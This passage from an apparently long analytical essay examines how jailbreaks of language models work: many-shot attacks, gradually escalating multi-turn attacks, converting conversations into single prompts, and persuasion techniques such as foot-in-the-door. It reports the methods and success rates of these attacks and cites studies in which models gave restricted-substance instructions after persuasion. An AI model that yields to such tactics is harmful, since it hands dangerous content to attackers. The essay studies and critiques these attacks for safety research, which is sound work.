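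The same kind of curve appeared on question sets unrelated to safety, such as trivia and logic puzzles. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack and normal in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, it may be hard to remove the weakness without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples.

### Examples as evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for this effect in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. On their account, the model behaves as if it assigns a probability to each of several tasks the text might come from. Each task has a prior, its probability before any examples, and each example raises or lowers that probability according to Bayes' theorem.

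For a jailbreak, two possibilities are enough. Either the text shows an assistant that answers everything, or it shows one that refuses harmful requests. Write p₁ for the probability of an example under the compliant assistant and p₂ for its probability under the refusing one. In a simplified form of the argument,

odds of the compliant assistant after n examples = prior odds × (p₁/p₂)ⁿ

Suppose the prior odds that the assistant is compliant are 1 to 999, and each example doubles them because it is twice as likely to come from a compliant assistant. After five examples the odds are 32 to 999, a probability of about 3 per cent. After ten they are roughly even, and after 15 the probability is 97 per cent. The early examples therefore seem to do almost nothing, and then the behaviour changes quite suddenly.

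Now suppose safety training cuts the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million. The attacker then needs 20 examples to reach even odds instead of ten. This thousandfold reduction adds only ten examples because training has changed the prior without changing what the examples are evidence for. On this view, safety training makes the compliant assistant a rare character, but the model can still write as that character once the text makes clear that this character is speaking.

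Arora and colleagues first tested the idea on small models that they trained on artificial data from five known sources. Modest amounts of further training to favour one source mainly changed the prior. They then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The tuned version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the estimated probability of that behaviour approached 1 in both versions.

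The Bayesian formula fit the data about as well as its rivals. Across seven Llama and Gemma models, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Their formula did best on the artificial data when it had to predict the rest of a curve from the first 5 per cent.

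Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a further prediction in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. If steering a model's activations changes its prior and in-context examples add evidence, the two effects should add up in log odds. They steered activations in a chosen direction, much as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis, and combined this with up to 128 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, a formula that adds the two effects in this way predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. In the formula, evidence grows as n¹⁻ᵃ instead of n, where n is the number of examples, so later examples count for less than earlier ones.

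Most of Bigelow and colleagues' tests used yes-or-no questions about personality, which are very different from requests for dangerous instructions. The model's "belief" in their account is a probability in a formula, so the account does not require the model to have any opinion of the user.

### When the examples are harmless

Some results do not fit the idea that examples work as evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material and ended each with one of 50 harmful questions. On Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones did, and meaningless text also weakened them. Prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. The attacks' success rate also fell over part of the range of prompt lengths before rising again near the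 maximum, which a power law does not predict.

Everyday exchanges provide little evidence of whether an assistant would answer a harmful question, and meaningless text provides none. Length alone may make safety training less reliable. But most of these prompts also began with an instruction to play a malicious role, which could have weakened refusals before the model reached any example. When the instruction was safe, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length.

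Kim and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning. That version gave more harmful answers after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as the Bayesian account predicts. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. Meta had reported strengthening Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so the tuning may have taught the model to resist the familiar form of the attack without making it reliable in long prompts generally.

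### Attempts to fix it

Anil and colleagues got their best defence result by putting warnings against jailbreaks before and after the user's prompt. This cut the success rate of a 205-example attack on deception questions from 61 to 2 per cent, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54 per cent. They did not test whether the warnings made the model less useful for ordinary work. Anthropic wrote in April 2024 that it had put some mitigations in place.

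*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found the same power-law pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and tested two other defences on the model. The first, input sanitization, removes speaker markers from the user's text, so an attacker has to make up substitutes. The second, fine-tuning, trained the model further on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response, and half of those attacks used made-up markers.

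When the model was defended by neither fine-tuning nor sanitization, two AI judges found 45 per cent of its responses to one set of harmful questions inappropriate, and 97 per cent of its responses on a test that used examples of insults. Fine-tuning reduced both figures to about 2 per cent. Sanitization alone stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but the model still responded inappropriately in about 64 per cent of the insult tests.

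Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, contrary to what Anil and colleagues found. On three of the four test sets, more examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. With sanitized input, fine-tuning raised the intercept slightly on two sets and left it about the same on the others. Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded because it included attacks with made-up markers.

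The experiment used a small model and at most 48 examples. On the remaining test set, the slope still suggested an eventual jailbreak, which Ackerman and Panickssery projected would take about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, but Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on up to 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could send a prompt that long.

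The fine-tuned model kept its ability to learn a new task from examples and refused fewer harmless requests than before. But in side-by-side comparisons of ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's.

Developers can also use a guardrail, a separate program that checks text for unsafe content. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that guardrails and their benchmarks still focus almost entirely on short text. The newest models in the many-shot experiments date from 2024, so the published success rates may not apply to the long-context models of 2026.

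### Accomplices and invented examples

Many-shot jailbreaking lacks the slow build-up of a con. Anil and colleagues shuffled their examples, so the requests did not grow steadily more serious, and sent them all at once, which left no time to win trust. Order also doesn't matter in the simple Bayesian formula, since multiplying the same factors in a different order gives the same odds.

In a con, the closest equivalent to these in-context examples is the accomplice who pretends to have won, like the supposed customers of the big store. Psychologists call the tendency to take other people's behaviour as a guide to one's own social proof. The accomplices provide false evidence that the scheme pays, much as hundreds of invented exchanges do that an assistant answers everything.

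The effect of the warnings fits this comparison, since a mark who learned that the other customers were actors would probably keep his money. But a warning against jailbreaks is also an instruction to refuse, so the experiment can't show whether the model gave less weight to the examples or just followed the instruction.

Unlike an accomplice's words, which come from another person, the invented replies are labeled as the assistant's own. It is as if Furey had shown Norfleet a forged record of Norfleet's own bets. Norfleet would have known he hadn't placed them, but the model can't check whether it wrote the replies.

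Experiments that changed the labels give mixed evidence on whether this matters. With Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The slope hardly changed, and the attack seemed to become more effective. Over the course of the examples, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels became more like those of the real ones, so it may have processed the replies as the assistant's anyway. On the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, made-up markers prevented most jailbreaks, but Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model didn't fully understand the markers.

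Accomplices also show the mark a reward that he wants for himself. The invented exchanges contain no reward, only a pattern to continue. Honest examples of translation or trivia work in a similar way without deceiving anyone. Social proof is an even weaker explanation for Kim and colleagues' results with meaningless text, which contains no behaviour to copy.

In-context learning probably contributes to multi-turn attacks too, because these attacks also fill the conversation history with compliant answers. But the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. Five invented exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, whereas Blueprint often succeeded against newer models within four turns. Although the tasks and models were different, and Blueprint could try many plans before settling on one, its few connected turns seem to have achieved more than the same number of shuffled examples.

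## Does escalation matter, or only more attempts?

Several of the best-known success rates come from tests that allow more than one attempt per task, so multi-turn jailbreaks may work simply because the attacker gets more chances than someone who asks once.

Multi-turn jailbreaks might work because of ordered escalation, length or extra attempts, and each explanation predicts something different. If ordered escalation is the cause, the same messages in another order should do worse. If length is the cause, a long conversation should weaken refusals whatever it contains. If extra attempts are the cause, asking the same question many times should work about as well as building up to it. Only ordered escalation looks much like a con, whereas an attacker who relies on repeated attempts is more like a thief who tries every car door on a street.

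### What repeated tries can do

An attack that works one time in five has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four independent tries, and an 89 per cent chance in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In practice, some requests are harder than others, which makes repetition less effective. If half the requests never work and the other half work 40 per cent of the time, the average success rate per try is still 20 per cent, but ten tries succeed on only about half of the requests.

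In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran ready-made attack conversations up to ten times each against five models. Against Llama 3.1 8B, conversations from RedQueen, an older collection built from 40 templates, succeeded 7.0 per cent of the time with one try, 21.2 per cent within five tries and 33.6 per cent within ten. Repetition alone therefore raised the success rate almost fivefold. If all the conversations had been equally likely to work, the rate would have reached 52 per cent within ten tries.

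Some of that rise may come from errors by the judge, Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. People checked its verdicts on a sample of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and found that it had marked 2.4 per cent of the harmless ones as harmful. If such errors are independent, a conversation that never produces a harmful answer still has a 22 per cent chance of being counted as a success within ten tries.

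Song and colleagues found similar evidence when they ran part of their own collection with the target model's temperature at zero, a setting that makes it pick the most probable token every time. Ten runs of the same conversation should give nearly the same replies at this setting, but the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 58.8 per cent with one try to 89.9 per cent within ten. Song and colleagues do not explain the rise. Tiny differences in computation can alter a reply even at temperature zero, but an inconsistent judge would also raise the success rate.

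### Asking again or building up

Li and colleagues compared repetition with escalation, using 100 forbidden requests. In the direct condition, they sent each request once. In the persistence condition, they sent it again after each refusal, slightly reworded, up to ten times. In the escalation condition, they used Weng and colleagues' foot-in-the-door attack, which starts from safe topics, for up to ten turns. GPT-4o scored all the answers, and an attempt succeeded if any answer scored at least 4 out of 5.

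The last column of the table is calculated from the direct rates, not measured in the experiment. It gives the success rate that ten independent tries would reach if all the requests were equally hard.

| Target model | Direct | Persistence | Escalation | Ten independent tries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
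| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Persistence added only two to six percentage points to the direct rate, while escalation added 39 to 62. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that how an attacker organises the conversation matters beyond the number of queries.

The calculated column weakens that conclusion. On GPT-4o, ten independent tries could in principle do as well as escalation did. The calculated figure is an upper limit because requests differ in difficulty, but persistence fell so far below it that persistence may not have been a fair control.

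The persistence condition was probably not a fair test of extra attempts. The retries followed one another in a single conversation, so every refusal stayed in the history, where it may have made the next refusal more likely. The foot-in-the-door attack deletes refused requests, so its history is cleaner. An attacker who opens a new chat for each try might do much better than one who keeps asking in the same chat.

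Trying each request in ten fresh chats would have been a better control. The repeated runs of ready-made conversations give a rough idea of what that might show. In ten tries on Llama 3.1 8B, the RedQueen conversations reached 65 per cent of their calculated ceiling, and those from another collection, SafeDialBench, reached 49 per cent of theirs. If direct requests to GPT-4o fell short of their ceiling by similar proportions, ten fresh tries would succeed on 36 to 47 per cent of them. This estimate is little better than a guess, because it borrows figures from another model and other requests. It suggests that more attempts could explain a good part, but not all, of the gap between 12 and 71 per cent.

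### Changing the order

In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and varied the questions that came before each of 50 forbidden requests. They drew these from a collection in which each question is labeled by how malicious it is. The level of malice rose with each question in one version, stayed low in another, and followed a random order in the third. All seven target models were open models from 2023 or 2024.

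| Target model | Rising levels | Low levels repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The rising order averaged 89 per cent, against 77 for repeated low-level questions and 60 for random order. No alternative beat it on any model, but repeated low-level questions matched it on both Vicuna models, and random order matched it on Mistral.

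Several of the other gaps are small. With 50 requests, each one equals two percentage points, so on Qwen2 the rising order beat one alternative by two requests and the other by three. Llama-3 was the only model on which it beat both by a wide margin, 17 and 18 requests.

Results also varied between experiments. When Li and colleagues later retested an evenly rising sequence on the same models and final requests, its success rate rose from 74 to 96 per cent on ChatGLM and fell from 82 to 68 per cent on Llama-3. The auxiliary questions may have differed, but these changes of 22 and 14 points are larger than many of the differences in the table.

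The version that repeats low-level questions comes closest to testing the effect of conversation length alone. On Llama-3, the success rate apparently started at zero, because the gain Li and colleagues report equals the final rate. Repeated low-level questions raised it to 46 per cent and escalating questions raised it to 82 per cent, so more than half of the increase happened without escalation. Even the lowest-level questions were somewhat malicious, though, so they were not neutral filler.

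The number of turns can't explain the results on Vicuna. The random-order version had as many turns as the other two, yet success fell to 24 and 28 per cent. Perhaps a severe question near the start drew a refusal, which then stayed in the conversation history. If so, ordering questions from mild to severe may help mainly by avoiding early refusals. That would still be an effect of order, but a different one from the effect in a confidence game, where the mark grows more committed with each step.

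Li and colleagues also tested the components of an attack called ActorAttack. It approaches the same goal from several angles, each in its own conversation, and prepares a chain of questions that leads from each angle to the goal. Adding angles, which gives the attacker more attempts, raised success on all three models they tested, though the gains levelled off. Removing the chains while keeping the same number of angles lowered success substantially. In this attack, at least, both extra attempts and a connected series of questions helped.

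### Equal budgets and stricter judges

Most papers on multi-turn jailbreaks test a new attack with its own budget and its own judge. To see how much these choices matter, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five published attacks on the same 159 harmful tasks. They tested each attack under two budgets. The generous one came from the attack's original paper and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited one allowed at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also scored the answers with three judges and counted a success only if all three agreed.

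| Attack | GPT-4o, generous budget, own judge | GPT-4o, limited budget, three judges | GPT-5, generous budget, own judge | GPT-5, limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |

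ActorBreaker is another name for ActorAttack. Chain of Attack is a planned sequence of questions that move closer in meaning to the goal.

Attacks that restart or switch plans succeeded much less often with a smaller budget. As scored by their original judges, X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 56.6 to 31.8 per cent, and Chain of Attack's fell from 81.1 to 45.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such success rates partly measure how much the attacker could search.

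Crescendo and foot-in-the-door, the two attacks that rely most plainly on gradual escalation, were much less sensitive to limits on restarts. On GPT-5, foot-in-the-door lost 5.7 points under those limits and Crescendo gained 0.8. Restarts were therefore not the main source of their success, though even the limited setting allowed some retries.

Foot-in-the-door's success rate on GPT-4o dropped from 86.8 to 17.6 per cent when the judging rule changed to require agreement among all three judges. The budget and the answers stayed the same. This rule is strict, because a single false negative cancels a real success, but Crescendo's rate dropped only from 74.2 to 64.8 per cent under it.

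This matters for the comparison with persistence, which used the foot-in-the-door attack and only one judge. Conversations that approach a forbidden topic gradually produce a lot of related material that falls short of what the attacker asked for. A lenient judge will count some of it as a success, but is unlikely to make that mistake with a plain refusal. The judge in that comparison used a different prompt and a threshold of 4 out of 5, so the 71 per cent on GPT-4o may not shrink as much as Zhang and colleagues' figure did. Still, the result would be more convincing if several judges had scored the same answers.

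Zhang and colleagues next took Crescendo and replaced parts of it with parts from other attacks, keeping the budget fixed. Replacing its method of writing messages lowered success substantially, while changing its rules for retrying and restarting had more moderate effects. This suggests that the content of the messages matters, not only the number of attempts. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message in response to the model's last reply, which may be part of their advantage. The experiment did not separate the effect of this adaptation from that of the order of the requests.

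A further test, comparing X-Teaming with Crescendo, supports the case for repeated sampling. X-Teaming normally prepares a set of distinct plans and uses a new one for each run. Crescendo follows the same general strategy every time, but random variation in the attacker model's wording produces a different conversation. Over many runs the two reached comparable success rates, and Crescendo reached most of its final rate within the first few. Repeating one decent strategy can therefore replace much of the planning. But every run was an escalating conversation, so this result can't show that escalation is unnecessary.

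### One prompt instead of a conversation

If a model's own earlier answers are essential to a multi-turn jailbreak, the attack should fail when someone puts all of its requests into one message. *M2S* (2025) describes methods for doing this. The motivation was practical, because multi-turn attacks by people had succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on a standard set of harmful tasks but took a lot of expert time.

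AIM Intelligence's *Quick-Take One-Shot is Enough* (2025) reports that multi-turn jailbreaks converted into single prompts succeeded up to 95.9 per cent of the time on Mistral-7B and beat the original conversations by 17.5 percentage points on GPT-4o. Both figures come from a short company post, and the choice of the most striking results may make the conversion look more reliable than it is.

Even so, earlier agreement doesn't easily explain why converted attacks work, because the model reads every request before it replies and so hasn't yet agreed to anything. Many-shot jailbreaking also works without real agreement, but its invented dialogues at least contain replies that look like the model's own.

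Converting multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts gives weaker evidence about whether the order of requests matters. A single prompt can still list requests from mild to severe, and the model processes the mild ones as context for the rest. The converted attacks also began as conversations that people had worked out by hand, so the single prompts benefit from that earlier search. A fair comparison with ordinary single-message attacks would have to include that effort.

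### Do more turns help?

Song and colleagues built a collection of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. They compared these with single-message attacks on the same goals and found that the conversations' advantage grew with the number of turns. For the kinds of harm on which single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

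The way they built the collection may explain much of this. They trained models to write attack conversations, tested the conversations on several target models, and kept those that succeeded often enough. The comparison is therefore between conversations already selected for success and single messages written by a different system, so the number of turns is only one of the differences between them.

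A smaller test by Song and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They had their trained models turn 50 new harmful requests into conversations, then tried each conversation once, without selecting the successful ones.

| Target model | Original single request | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
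| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations did better than single requests on all three models, but by only 3 to 13 points. Going beyond six turns helped slightly on two models and hurt on the third. The models that wrote the attacks had trained mostly on shorter conversations, and their longer conversations strayed further from the original goal, which may have made them less effective. There is no sign here that length alone has a large effect over this range. Kim and colleagues found that length weakened refusals, but in far longer prompts, up to 128,000 tokens.

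The measured success rate of these scripted attacks also depended on which model judged them. When Song and colleagues tried an older collection called CoSafe on GPT-5, the success rate was 0.6 per cent with Llama Guard as the judge and 51.9 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. Because judges can differ this much, a ten-point difference between two kinds of attack means little unless the judge has been checked against human judgements.

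### How much of the success escalation explains

Extra attempts clearly explain part, but not all, of the published success rates, and for some attacks they explain a large part. Crescendo kept most of its success on GPT-4o when limited to ten exchanges and graded by three strict judges, and its messages worked better than those of other attacks with the same budget. Song and colleagues also gave X-Teaming only one attempt per goal, and it still succeeded on 49.9 per cent of goals against GPT-4.1-mini, as graded by Llama Guard.

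The content of a connected conversation therefore matters, but it is much less certain that a gradual rise in severity is the reason. The only direct test of order used the seven older open models, and a rising sequence clearly beat both alternatives on only one of them. A better experiment would use the same messages in different orders, start each attempt in a new chat, and have several judges score every answer. It would also compare escalating conversations with harmless ones of equal length on the same subject.

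Newer models have had less of this kind of testing, and the comparison with persistence used models from 2024. Zhang and colleagues included GPT-5, on which no attack succeeded more than 25.2 per cent of the time under the strict rules. They also combined Crescendo's messages with X-Teaming's rules for retrying and changing course. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The choice of messages and the use of attempts therefore probably still matter on newer models, but that test used a single judge and did not vary the order of requests.

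### Long conversations without an attacker

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody is trying to break them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) responded to cases of people using ChatGPT during acute personal crises. A week later, THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that the company had acknowledged that its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones. The safeguards may then let through harmful content they would normally block.

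These users had no hidden goal, so deliberate escalation can't be the cause, but the length of the conversations may be. Lu and colleagues found that models drift from their usual character in therapy-like conversations, which suggests that the subject matters too. A conversation about someone's distress can also become more serious without anyone intending it, which somewhat resembles the gradual escalation of an attack.

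A long conversation also provides more chances for failure, simply because it contains more replies. If each reply had a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one harmful reply. Long conversations would therefore look less safe even if the safeguards worked equally well throughout. OpenAI's acknowledgement goes further, since it concerns safeguards that get worse. Measuring that decline would require the failure rate per reply at different points in a conversation.

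The same problem affects claims of improvement. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. According to The Decoder, the company also claimed that the updated model was over 95 per cent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. That is a strong result if it means that 95 per cent of conversations go well from beginning to end. But if it means 95 per cent of replies, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 difficult moments would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure.

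OpenAI later tested giving ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context. By the company's own figures, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. This suggests that the model also sometimes fails in long conversations because the signs of danger are scattered across many messages, none of which looks alarming alone, as an attacker who builds up slowly intends.

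## Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

People who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. Researchers compare gradual escalation with this effect more often than with any other in human psychology. Psychologists have tested it on people since the 1960s, and since 2025 several groups have run versions of the same experiments on language models.

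### How strong the effect is in people

In *Compliance without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) reported the two experiments that made the technique famous. In the first, they asked people eight questions about household soap, and later asked them to let a team into their homes for two hours to list the products there. About 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of people who heard only the large request. In the second, the effect appeared even when different people made the two requests.

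*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original study's. In its own replication, the technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but failed in Poland.

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gives a better idea of the usual size. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of r = .17 between hearing the small request first and agreeing to the large one. For two groups of equal size,

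r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p̄(1 − p̄)))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that agree and p̄ is the share of everyone who agrees. If half of all the people agree, the denominator is 1 and r is simply the difference between the groups. An r of .17 then means that about 58 per cent agree after a small request and 42 per cent without one. By the same formula, Freedman and Fraser's first result comes to about .32.

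Even this modest effect appeared only when the request was prosocial, meaning it helped other people or a good cause. Requests for forbidden instructions and invitations to profit from inside information are hardly prosocial. The result also depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. One popular theory is that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as helpful. Payment should weaken that self-image because it gives them another reason for having agreed. A convincer is a payment, so Norfleet's $800 probably worked in some other way.

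Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, lists six processes that a small first request may set off:

- self-perception, in which people infer what they are like from what they have just done
- consistency, the wish to act as they acted before
- commitment, the feeling of being bound to a course of action
- attributions, the explanations people give for behaviour
- conformity, or going along with what others do
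- reactance, or resisting because they feel pushed

Burger argues that the combined effects of these six processes explain both the technique's successes and the studies in which it failed or backfired. That may be true, but an account with six processes, some of which have opposing effects, can fit almost any result. So if a model complies more often after a small request, this does not show which of the processes, if any, has a counterpart in the model.

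### Raising the price after a yes

In the low-ball, a related sales tactic, the seller gets someone to agree to one price and then raises it. A car dealer might settle on a figure with a customer, then claim to have discovered that the car costs $500 more. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) pooled 19 studies and found that 53.7 per cent of people who were low-balled agreed to the higher price, compared with 32.6 per cent of those who heard only the higher price. The correlation between the tactic and agreement is .21, slightly above the one for foot-in-the-door.

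The low-ball works only if the increase is small. In one of the studies, researchers eventually asked everyone for a $2 charitable donation. When they asked for $2 straight away, 26.3 per cent of people gave it. When they first asked for $1.50, 40.5 per cent gave the full $2, but when they started at 50 cents, only 10.8 per cent did. Across five comparisons with large increases, the low-ball did slightly worse than asking outright, though the difference could be due to chance.

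This is a problem for explanations of cons that rely on consistency pressure. Norfleet's swindlers went from investing $800 of his winnings to asking for $20,000 of his own money, which is 25 times as much. Nothing in the low-ball research suggests that his earlier agreement could have led him to accept such a large increase. A better explanation is that he thought he was rescuing $28,000. Jailbreaks that escalate in small steps are closer to the conditions in which the low-ball works.

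Burger and Caputo consider three reasons for the effect. People may feel committed to the action, feel committed to the person who asked, or worry about looking insincere. Two studies support commitment to the person, since the effect shrank or vanished when someone else named the higher price. In two others, researchers interrupted people before they could say yes aloud, and fewer of them then accepted the higher price. That fits a worry about looking insincere, but it also fits both kinds of commitment, since people usually feel more bound by a promise they make in public.

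### Small requests to a model

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tried seven classic principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance, and wrote each request with and without the persuasion. Compliance rose from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent. The principle they call commitment, which is foot-in-the-door, had the largest effect. The model called the user a jerk 19 per cent of the time in reply to a direct request, and every time after it had first used a milder insult. (Another passage of the same summary gives the starting figure as 10 per cent.)

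Calling someone a jerk is a very mild offence, and GPT-4o mini was a small model. For *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), the same group therefore ran a harder test on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason in text before they answer. Every request was for instructions to make one of six regulated substances. The test comprised 126,000 conversations, with 500 runs for each combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions of each request. Overall compliance rose from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent.

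| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request of the same kind, already answered | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A family tie with the person asking | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A remark that others commonly do this | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A hint that time is running out | 54% | 63% |
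| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | More effort by the user on the model's behalf | 24% | 31% |

Commitment raised compliance by 36 percentage points, while the other six principles raised it by about 12 on average. By the formula above, the commitment result corresponds to r = .38, more than twice the average for people, even though the request was not prosocial. The researchers had picked substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, which left plenty of room for an effect to show. Still, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant.

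The third column of the table shows how much compliance depends on wording. None of the requests in that column used the persuasion under test, yet compliance ranged from 19 to 57 per cent. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking of the principles. A language model graded the answers, largely by how specific they were about things such as quantities and temperatures, and a specific answer can still be wrong.

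The average gain was 16 points, down from about 39 in the 2025 study. Meincke and colleagues attribute the drop to the newer models and the harder request, but the experiments do not separate the two. During testing, the newer models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them.

In the published example of the commitment test, the direct version contains only the final question. The persuasive version also contains an earlier question about a related substance and a complete answer to it. That earlier exchange is a small agreement, but it is also a worked example of the kind of answer the user wants, so in-context learning could produce some of the rise in compliance without any pressure to be consistent.

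### When a harmless question makes refusal more likely

Another experiment, which included the same three models, produced almost the opposite result. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. It mainly studied door-in-the-face, in which someone asks for too much, gets refused, and then asks for less, but it also included a condition that began with a small agreement.

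Each conversation ended with the user naming a class of real institutions and asking which one, in the model's opinion, deserved a particular criticism. In one condition, this request came on its own. In the warm-up condition, the model first answered a neutral factual question about the same class of institutions. In the door-in-the-face condition, the user first asked the model to rank every member of the class, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. The model usually refused, and the user then made the smaller request. Jordan ran each of 60 such requests ten times per condition, and counted an answer as compliant only if two judge models from other companies both rated it that way.

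| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the extreme request | Change from direct to extreme-first (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
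| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |

Asking the harmless question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. Haiku 4.5 went from answering almost a third of the requests to answering almost none. If any earlier agreement were enough to make a model more compliant, compliance should have risen.

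The two studies do not contradict each other, because the model's earlier answers were different in kind. In the drug test, the model had already given instructions of the kind it was finally asked for. In Jordan's warm-up, it had given a neutral factual answer and was then asked for a hostile opinion. An earlier answer seems to make similar answers more likely, whether or not that helps the person asking. This would also explain why Crescendo bases its next request on the model's last reply, and why Weng and colleagues' attack lost much of its success when they jumped from the opening steps to the final request.

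### Asking for too much first

In people, door-in-the-face is about as weak as foot-in-the-door. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon put it at r = .15, again only for prosocial requests, and only when little time passed between the two requests. The original 1975 experiment, by Robert Cialdini and others, found a much larger effect, with 50.0 per cent of people agreeing to the smaller request after refusing a larger one and 16.7 per cent agreeing without that earlier refusal. Psychologists who repeated the experiment with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they found almost exactly the same pattern. The usual explanation is that people treat the smaller request as a concession and feel they owe one in return.

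The technique raised compliance on four of the five Anthropic models but lowered it on the fifth, Haiku 4.5, and on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, so their starting rates don't explain why the technique affected them differently.

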